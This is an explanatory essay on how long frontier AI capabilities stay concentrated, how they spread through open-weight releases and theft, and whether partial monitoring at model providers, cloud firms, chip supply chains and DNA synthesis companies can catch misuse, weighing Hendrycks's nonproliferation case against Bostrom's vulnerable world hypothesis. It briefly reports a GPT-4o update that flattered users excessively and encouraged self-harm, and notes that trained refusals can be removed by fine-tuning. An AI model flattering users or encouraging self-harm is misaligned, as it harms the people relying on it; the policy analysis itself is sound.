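# How long the most capable AI stays in few hands, and whether partial monitoring can catch its misuse

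## What it means for AI capabilities to be concentrated, to spread and to be monitored

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some months later models that anyone can download reach about the same level. Much of the debate over AI misuse concerns that interval. Once a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help design a pathogen, people disagree about who else will be able to do it, how soon, and who would notice.

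A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, but it can still do everything it could do before. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear at the frontier first. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* explains that these capabilities require a high level of performance, which the developers who spend most on compute (the computing work of training or running a model) reach first. The paper mentions specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host as an exception. These models could help someone make a weapon and may take little compute to train.

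The capability later spreads from its first developers to many other actors, a process called diffusion. A rival may train an equivalent model, the first developer may publish its own, or a thief may copy it.

### Closed and open-weight models

What a developer can do about misuse depends mostly on who holds the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and everyone else uses the model through a service the developer controls, such as a chatbot or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, change it and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,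 2026) points out that the common label "open source" is usually wrong for such models, because most developers withhold the training code and data.

When someone asks a closed model for help with an attack, the request goes to the developer's servers, where the developer can log it along with the account that sent it. The developer can run a classifier, a second program that flags harmful text, on the request and the reply, and can refuse to answer. If the account keeps trying, the developer can ban it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can check who its customers are and can repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

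None of this works on a copy that runs on somebody else's machine. No request reaches the developer, so it has nothing to log and no account to ban. The developer may supply a filter with the weights, but the filter is a separate program that the user can switch off. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove, because the user can undo them by training the model further on suitable examples, which is known as fine-tuning.

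The loss is also permanent, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. They are unlikely to be hostile to open release, since several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies.

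*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some of the benefits of publishing a model's weights. Users can run the model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to a specific task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can also do safety work that requires the weights. A hospital whose records must stay on the premises has good reason to want such a model.

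Access to an AI model ranges from fully closed to fully open, with several degrees in between. A company may keep a model for internal use, offer it only inside an app, sell access through an API, or let customers fine-tune it on the company's own servers. It may also stage access by releasing the model first to vetted users and only later, or never, to the public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the important boundary at the point where the developer can no longer update its filters, revoke access or shut the system down, as happens when it publishes the weights.

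Even after a model's weights are released, other companies keep some control over its use. Most people get weights from a hosting site, and many run them on rented servers. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a US ban could cover both, but concedes that it could not easily reach offshore facilities. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They write that removing a model from hosting sites deters casual users, but that a motivated user can find a copy somebody saved or posted elsewhere. That seems right, and it means that a takedown is least effective against motivated users, who are the main people it is meant to stop.

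Closed models can also spread through theft. A thief who copied the weights would have a frontier model without its safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### Three things that can be concentrated

AI being "in few hands" can mean that few organisations can train a frontier model, that few people have access to a finished one, or that few have the compute to run many copies. Each of these can change separately.

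Training a leading model demands the most resources. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, as well as people who know how to use them. The ability to train such a model spreads as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Heim and Pilz stress that this happens even if the leading companies never share a model, because others can eventually afford to train an equivalent. The leaders benefit from the same improvements and may use them to move further ahead.

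Access to a finished model can spread much faster, in the time it takes to download a file. If a company publishes a model's weights, a firm of ten people can have a model it could never have trained, though it is no closer to training the next one. A company may instead withhold its model from everyone, which keeps access narrow for now but doesn't stop a rival from training its own.

Running a model also takes compute, which engineers call inference compute. A single copy needs very little compared with training, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that engineers can often compress a large model so that it runs on a wider variety of hardware. Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest open-weight models still take substantial compute and expertise to serve, and conclude that the risk from these models lies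 mainly with well-resourced actors. Running thousands of copies at once takes far more compute, so a large company keeps its advantage there even when everybody has the same weights. It could use that advantage for defence, for instance to search its software for flaws before an attacker does.

Whether someone needs one copy of a capable model or many depends on the harm they intend. Someone who wants advice on making a single pathogen needs access to one capable model for a while, but someone who wants to probe every hospital network in a country in one night needs a great many copies. Limits on chips might well hamper the attack on the hospitals without affecting the person trying to make a pathogen.

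### Four places where monitoring can sit

In practice, monitoring is partial, covering only some models, users, uses or suppliers. It can be done at four main points, and the people working at each see different information.

**The model provider**, the company that runs the model for its customers, sees the most. Its staff and software can read requests and replies, connect them to an account, and look for patterns over weeks. They can't see what the customer does next. A company testing its own network and an attacker targeting someone else's may send the same request for help finding a software flaw. Requests can also arrive through another firm's application, in which case the provider deals with that firm and not with the person typing. Tse and colleagues therefore describe even the API provider's view of downstream use as narrow. A provider also can't see how people use models that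 run elsewhere.

**The cloud provider.** Many developers and users rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider instead of owning them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what the provider can learn about these customers. It has their billing details, can measure how much compute they use, and can probably tell a large training run from a large inference job by how the hardware behaves. It cannot tell which model is running, or on what data, unless it looks at the customer's code and files. So a customer running an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards may look much like one running a translation service.

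Cloud companies can apply know-your-customer checks, as banks are required to, by verifying who their customers are and watching for signs of misuse. A customer's identity is easier to check than its purpose. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that a provider can ask what the compute is for but will struggle to verify the answer, and that some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. A customer can also split a job among several providers so that each handles only part of it. Checks are also difficult when a developer owns its data centres, because the supplier and the customer are then the same company.

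**The chip supply chain.** Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, trace their shipment and stop a sale. None of this is easy with an algorithm or a file of weights. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. There are also few chip sellers to watch. In early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on. Records of chip sales can show who might be able to train a frontier model, but not what anyone does with a chip after delivery, and they are of little use for finding one copy of a model on a modest machine.

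Some harms have a physical bottleneck because they need a material that a computer cannot supply. Someone with the design of a dangerous virus still has to turn it into a molecule, commonly by ordering the DNA from a company that makes it. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls these companies the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, screening roughly means that the company compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

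Unlike the other three checks, this one applies whether the design came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. But it may miss a dangerous new sequence that resembles nothing in the database, or fragments that look harmless when ordered one at a time. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published by the trade outlet GEN, calls for companies to keep records so that investigators can trace the pieces later. The rules also differ between buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative), notes that the new US policy applies to federally funded science and leaves the rest to Congress. There is no equivalent checkpoint for fraud or hacking, which don't involve ordering a physical product.

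### Coverage, lag and displacement

Coverage is the share of misuse attempts that pass through a monitored system. Imagine a town with ten shops that sell alcohol, eight of which ask young customers for proof of age. If teenagers try all ten equally often, coverage is 80 percent. That is not yet the share the town catches, because a clerk may miss a forged card. If clerks spot nine in ten of the attempts they check, the share caught is

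coverage × detection rate = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

The definition of coverage counts attempts at misuse, not customers or sales. Monitored services could handle nearly all of the world's AI traffic and still have low coverage if the few people with bad intentions mostly use unmonitored ones.

Displacement is the movement of misuse from monitored systems to unmonitored ones. A speed camera on the main road sends some drivers down a parallel street, so the camera records fewer offences, though the town may have as much speeding as before. In the shop example, if teenagers learn which two shops never ask and coverage falls to 20 percent, the share caught falls to 18 percent without any clerk becoming less careful. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that misuse has decreased or that it has moved.

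Lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a model available to a wider group, usually an open-weight one. It depends on the skill and on what counts as matching it. For cyber skills, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. The lag is roughly equal to the preparation window, which is the time society has to build defences before a capability is widely available. In practice, the window is shorter if defenders learn about the capability late.

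The value of partial monitoring depends on the harm. A bank that stops 72 percent of frauds saves a great deal of money. Partial monitoring is less useful against an engineered pandemic. ChinaTalk observes that a biosecurity system can work 99.9 percent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap.

People draw three different conclusions from these facts. Some think governments and companies should restrict access to the most dangerous models and monitor the bottlenecks, because imperfect barriers still stop some attackers and delay others. Others think that if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and attackers can move to where nobody is monitoring, only near-complete monitoring would be enough. A third group expects the capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and would focus on preparing society while the lag lasts.

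## The case for restricting access and watching the bottlenecks

Governments try to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists by controlling the materials that go into them. Some people want to treat the most capable AI the same way. The best-known version of this proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Much of the paper is about how rival great powers might deter each other from racing to build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Its section on nonproliferation is about keeping dangerous capabilities away from what Hendrycks calls "rogue actors".

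In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare, Hendrycks uses that term for terrorists and others who are reckless, irrational or unconcerned with their own survival. Threats of retaliation work badly on such people, so the plan is to deny them the means to attack.

Hendrycks doesn't expect these measures to stop China or another superpower. He thinks spies could read nearly everything that happens inside the leading US companies by exploiting an unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging program their staff use. Keeping spies out would take years, and the companies could lose much of their workforce, since by his estimate a double-digit percentage of their top researchers are Chinese nationals. Terrorist groups have no comparable intelligence service, so a lower and more affordable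 standard of security could be enough to keep them out.

### Chips, weights and dangerous functions

Hendrycks and his co-authors would secure the chips that train and run AI, the weights of the most capable models, and access to those models' most dangerous functions.

Hendrycks's rule for chips is not to sell them to rogue actors and to know where the rest are. He put the price at upwards of $30,000 each, so a thousand of them cost at least $30 million, before the building and electricity. Few terrorist groups could afford that, and a seller would notice an unfamiliar customer who could. A government can require a licence for each large sale and check later that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. US controls on chip exports to China use similar tools against a rival state.

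Checking chips after they are sold may not require an inspector at every site. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres among the available measures. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a request from a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip smuggled to another continent cannot reply that quickly.

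Weights need a different kind of protection because they are a file. A developer can limit how many employees may copy it and cap the rate at which data leaves its servers, which makes a very large file slow to steal. These measures achieve little if the developer then publishes the weights, or if a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The policy therefore also implies that companies should not release the weights of a model with a sufficiently dangerous capability.

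The third measure leaves a model available but restricts what it will do for most people. Before release, the developer tests whether the model would help with, say, making a pathogen, and adds safeguards if it would. Hendrycks says the testing takes about a week and the safeguards against biological misuse are fairly easy to add. The developer can then offer the risky functions only to vetted users. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic did something like this in June 2026 when it released a public version of its Mythos model with limits on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its outputs).

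### The argument step by step

The case for this policy rests on a chain of claims:

1. A small number of people outside governments would cause mass harm if they were able to.
2. Advanced AI could make some of them able to.
3. Building such an AI takes inputs that are scarce and traceable.
4. Whoever controls those inputs can therefore deny the capability to most of these people, and monitors need to watch only the points where the inputs are scarce.

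Some individuals and groups want to kill on a large scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Until now, the people most willing to commit such an attack have seldom had the training to carry it out. Amodei fears that AI will supply it, and Gizmodo quotes his prediction that AI will raise a "disturbed loner" without discipline or skill to the level of a PhD virologist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduces passages in which he calls biology by far his greatest worry, because the potential destruction is so large and defence so difficult.

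How much AI adds is less certain. The defence policy scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say it is still unclear whether the risk of AI giving novices the knowledge to build such weapons is real or hypothetical. Their commentary, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), was written for AI Frontiers, whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks. They also observe that a country with more physics PhDs finds it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because a doctorate takes years among supervisors and colleagues who may notice something wrong, while a model can give advice within minutes to someone nobody is watching.

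The claim about inputs is easiest to defend for chips, which officials can count and trace. Sastry and colleagues add that large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Without reading anyone's messages, an agency with chip sales records and a list of large data centres could therefore get a fair idea of who can train a frontier model.

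But limits on chips do little to stop someone who needs only one copy of a dangerous model that already exists. Stopping that person depends on keeping weights secret and functions closed, which are both harder to police than a shipment of chips. So the conclusion about bottlenecks holds fairly well for attacks that need a huge number of copies, but much less well for the biological attacks that worry Amodei most.

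### Why partial coverage can be enough

Supporters of restriction expect barriers to stop the less capable attackers, but don't claim that every attacker will fail. Amodei suspects that unskilled people stand to gain the most from AI. Someone who can get round the safeguards, steal weights or assemble a cluster of smuggled chips probably has enough skill to be dangerous anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this reasoning holds. Suppose 100 people each want to carry out a mass attack and will try once.

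| | Number of people | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Share that the barrier keeps from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 90 | 0% | 1% | 80% |
| Skilled | 10 | 15% | 20% | 10% |

Without AI, these people would carry out 1.5 successful attacks on average (10 × 0.15). If all of them had the AI, the average would be 2.9 (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.20), so the AI adds 1.4 attacks. The barrier keeps 73 of the 100 people from using the AI, which lowers the average to 2.13. It prevents 55 percent of the attacks that the AI would add, but only 27 percent of all attacks.

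The 55 percent seems the fairer measure, since restrictions on AI aren't meant to stop attacks that would happen without it. But the figure depends heavily on who benefits from AI. If AI raised the skilled group's chance of success to 50 percent instead of 20, the same barrier would prevent only 24 percent of the added attacks. Amodei himself mentions evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If so, a barrier that screens people by skill could stop most would-be attackers and still leave much of the danger.

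Delay is worth having too, even if everyone gets the capability in the end. Suppose that hospitals need 18 months after a new hacking capability first appears to repair the flaws it can exploit, and that attackers in general get the capability after six. The attackers then have 12 months in which the hospitals are exposed. A policy that holds the capability back for another three months cuts the exposure to nine, a reduction of a quarter. More generally,

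period of exposure = time needed for defence − lag,

as long as the defence takes longer than the lag. The calculation assumes that defenders learn of the capability as soon as it appears and use the extra time. If no adequate defence is on the way, as may be true for some pathogens, a delay only postpones the danger. That still has some value, but much less than a delay that lasts until a defence is ready.

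### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI executives and supporters of an international AI regulator often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called it a model. Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison is misleading. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, a group of suppliers that provides material for power stations to some countries and refuses it to those seeking weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them, which for nuclear weapons is plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn consider them a poor one, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. They also expect Chinese firms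 to eventually learn to make what a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make now.

The most important difference between uranium and model weights is that weights can be copied. A country that gives away a kilogram of enriched uranium has a kilogram less, and the recipient can't turn it into two, but a developer that publishes a model's weights keeps them, and every recipient can make more copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, describes such models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. Supporters of restriction can reasonably answer that control has to come earlier, while the weights are still on a few companies' servers, but this leaves little room for error. A single published copy of a dangerous model could reach anyone, whereas the IAEA can lose track of some uranium without every country acquiring a bomb.

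The answer also requires Chinese developers to hold back their most dangerous models, since some of these developers now publish weights. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to share an interest in this. He calls chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atom bombs", and argues that neither country gains if small groups can threaten it. When Frazier asked whether China might pass advanced AI to militants to draw the United States into a war, Hendrycks replied that a pathogen can evolve, and that China would struggle to hand over some capabilities without others. I find this fairly persuasive for biology. The shared interest is probably weaker for cyberattacks, because although a computer worm can also spread beyond its target, a state can aim a cyberattack much more precisely than an epidemic.

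AI also has far more peaceful uses than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI, like electricity, is useful in almost every industry. A strict rule would so burden many harmless users. Hendrycks agrees that AI has both civilian and military uses, but replies that biology and chemistry do too. Governments restrict particular pathogens and chemicals through lists such as the US select agents list, and leave most biologists and chemical companies alone. A limit on AI help with dangerous virology is similarly narrow. Restrictions on chips or weights are much broader, because the same chip can serve a drug company or a video game studio.

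The comparison partly holds for detectability. A frontier training run is arguably easy to find because, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. But the trained model fits on ordinary storage devices, which give off no radiation or unusual heat. Inspectors could therefore have good evidence that a company trained a dangerous model without knowing who has a copy.

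Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. I think this difference matters less than they suggest. It holds for AI as a whole, but Hendrycks asks when a model acquires a specific skill, such as expert-level virology. There may well be a point at which a model becomes good enough to help a novice complete a task he would otherwise have failed. Controls on that skill can make sense even if AI in general has no such threshold.

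The policy doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison. Hendrycks said in the interview that AI is not "just a repeat of nuclear history", and he and Khoja call the parallel between their deterrence scheme and nuclear deterrence "pedagogical". Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can provide a "window of time" before competitors catch up. They would rather direct political effort toward standards and existing bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which already oversee areas where people use AI. Those bodies are well placed to check a medical device or an aircraft system, but they have little control over a person who is using a downloaded model to plan a crime.

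### The facts this view depends on

Restricting access to the most capable models helps only if defenders have time to prepare before other companies catch up. How much time they need depends on the defence. A company may repair a software flaw in days, while a new vaccine can take far longer. A lag of a few months might therefore justify holding back a model that finds software flaws but achieve very little against a pathogen. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, argues that controls on access to models with strong hacking skills, such as the US government's since-revoked export controls on Anthropic's models, can only be temporary because other companies soon catch up. Supporters of restriction can accept this as long as defenders finish their work first.

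This approach also depends on the bottlenecks staying narrow. Cheaper training would let more organisations build a dangerous model with fewer chips, and a new chip industry outside the control of the United States and its allies would give buyers another supplier. Horowitz and Kahn add that developers may find a way to make leading models that relies less on large amounts of compute. Chip records would then be much less useful for identifying who can build one. Even if none of this happens, open-weight models that lag only slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most criminal purposes, and their users would not need to pass through the chip bottleneck.

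## The case that only near-complete monitoring would be enough

A barrier that stops most attackers is useful when each attack does limited damage, but much less so when a single attack could kill a large share of humanity, because one person getting through may be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to work out what a society would have to do to survive a technology that made such attacks possible. He wrote about technology in general and mentioned AI mostly in passing, but his reasoning would apply to any AI that gave individuals this power.

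### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People also can't return a ball to the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

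Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of luck. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard a bomb would be to make. Bostrom imagines a world where it was easy, and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

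Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would keep guessing at the reason until they found it. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating the materials would be hopeless, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

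Restrictions on chips and weights work only if an attacker needs something scarce. In the easy-nukes case, an attacker needs nothing scarce, so the authorities can only monitor people.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and has three features:

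1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone opposes.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

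Stopping technological development altogether would avoid the danger, but he considers that unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. He concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing offers general protection against weapons that an individual can use. Better policing at home does little about a technology that tempts governments to attack, and he thinks such policing could even make wars between states worse.

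The argument applies even to weapons that are hard to make. Bostrom describes a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

### Why a small gap can defeat the scheme

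In the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers, 90 unskilled and 10 skilled, the barrier prevented 55 percent of the attacks AI would add. That is a large benefit if every attack is a separate tragedy. But if any one success would be a global catastrophe, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds, which the barrier lowers only from 96 percent to 90 percent.

Usually nobody knows how many successful attacks it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude for that number as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause such devastation would then cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He is discussing efforts to change people's motives, but the same holds if the police stop half of those people.

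An example with invented numbers shows why. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, or more than 8,000 people today. Suppose that devastating civilisation takes between one and 10,000 successful attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that everyone the police miss succeeds. The chance of devastation is then log₁₀(people missed) ÷ 4.

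| Share of willing people stopped | People missed | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 98% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 90% |
| 90% | 800 | 73% |
| 99% | 80 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 23% |

Stopping 90 percent of the attackers removes about a quarter of the risk, so partial monitoring has some value here. But the risk stays high until almost no attackers are left. If one attacker is certainly enough to cause a catastrophe, then even the eight people in the last row would cause one.

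The same reasoning applies to countries. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of controlling its citizens. He compares a well-run country that refused such controls on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. Near-complete monitoring therefore also requires some authority able to impose it on unwilling governments.

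### What the monitoring would involve

Bostrom's illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones upload continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP.

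The main gap in monitoring AI is the use of downloaded models on private computers. Such a system would cover it, because a camera around the user's neck can record the screen and keyboard.

The monitoring system would also have to exist before anyone needed it. Building it would take years, but there might be only hours or days of warning if a blogger explained how to turn a published biology result into a weapon. Bostrom therefore considers building the capability early and leaving most of it unused. He acknowledges that this means creating "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

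He does not say that anyone should build it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument supports surveillance roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether that support outweighs the dangers. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotech suppliers, but warns that these would cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a while.

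### Abuse and error

Bostrom himself says that surveillance on this scale could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs. AI makes this danger worse because, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes, it dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Such a regime could also last far longer, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones.

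Such a monitoring system may be as dangerous as what it is meant to prevent. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom counted a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow as an existential risk, the same category as extinction. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that a global security elite would decide what the safety of "humanity" requires, and that the interests of the most powerful states would be treated as everyone's.

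Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system to require consent from several independent parties before anyone sees the data, and to show each official only what the task requires. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic. The safeguards would help against a rogue official, but probably much less against a government that controls all the parties whose consent is required.

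Surveillance might also create new attackers. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. This is plausible, but on Bostrom's assumptions even doubling the residual would raise the risk only modestly, for the same reason that halving it does little good.

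Errors are harder to prevent by design. With 8,000 dangerous people among eight billion, software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million, or a thousand for every real plotter. An officer's review would clear many of them. Raising the threshold for suspicion would spare more innocent people but also miss more plotters, and even a few may be too many. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. He may well be right, but that support would be a weak argument for the system.

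### The political cost of extraordinary powers

Governments could try to control AI itself instead of monitoring everyone, but this too might require drastic powers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI is not a normal technology and suggested that this could justify extraordinary regulation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

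Kapoor and Narayanan list three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm they might cause or enable, before there is evidence of the harm. It burdens people who aren't responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal could misuse. And it uses emergency declarations or executive orders to bypass ordinary lawmaking. An intervention can have only some of these features, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They regard controls on chip exports as modest, for example, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

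They worry most that restrictions would escalate. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium was a bottleneck. Like Horowitz and Kahn, they see no good equivalent to that bottleneck in AI, so they expect any restriction to keep eroding. A government determined to make restrictions work would have to limit open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new powerful technology could then bring the same demands.

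Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software. It imposed export controls, proposed requiring every product to include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. If the government had succeeded in suppressing encryption, it would have done a lot of damage.

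Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Bostrom that partial restrictions give limited protection against a capability that keeps spreading. Bostrom takes this as a reason to consider much more control, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether resilience would work against the worst attacks. If it wouldn't, Kapoor and Narayanan's case for avoiding extraordinary powers is much weaker.

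### Is any technology so one-sided?

The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have similar theoretical lethality per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme scenarios that call for more government are hard to weigh against equally extreme ones that call for less.

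The missing trend is a good reason not to assume that the world is already vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about the future, since the easy bomb would also have appeared without a trend leading up to it. Ćirković objects instead that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones probably lie and avoid them. Bostrom partly agrees and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But a map would not stop a determined government or company from developing a dangerous technology anyway.

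Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, rejects worldwide surveillance under current conditions, partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom would presumably reply that a few are enough. That is true only if those few can also cause one and nobody can limit the damage afterwards.

### What would have to be true of AI

The argument applies to AI only if the dangerous capability is cheap to use, is widely held, can cause a catastrophe in a single use, and has no good defence against it.

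Open-weight models could make a capability widely held within months of its first appearance. Using it could still be difficult, because the largest models need substantial computing power to run and a biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. These obstacles matter less if one success could kill billions, as in Bostrom's example of a five-person team.

Most AI misuse could not cause a catastrophe in a single use. Fraud harms one victim at a time. A cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but an attacker would find it very hard to bring down civilisation with one intrusion, and companies can fix the flaw he used. For these harms, stopping most attacks prevents most of the damage, so monitoring does not need to cover everyone.

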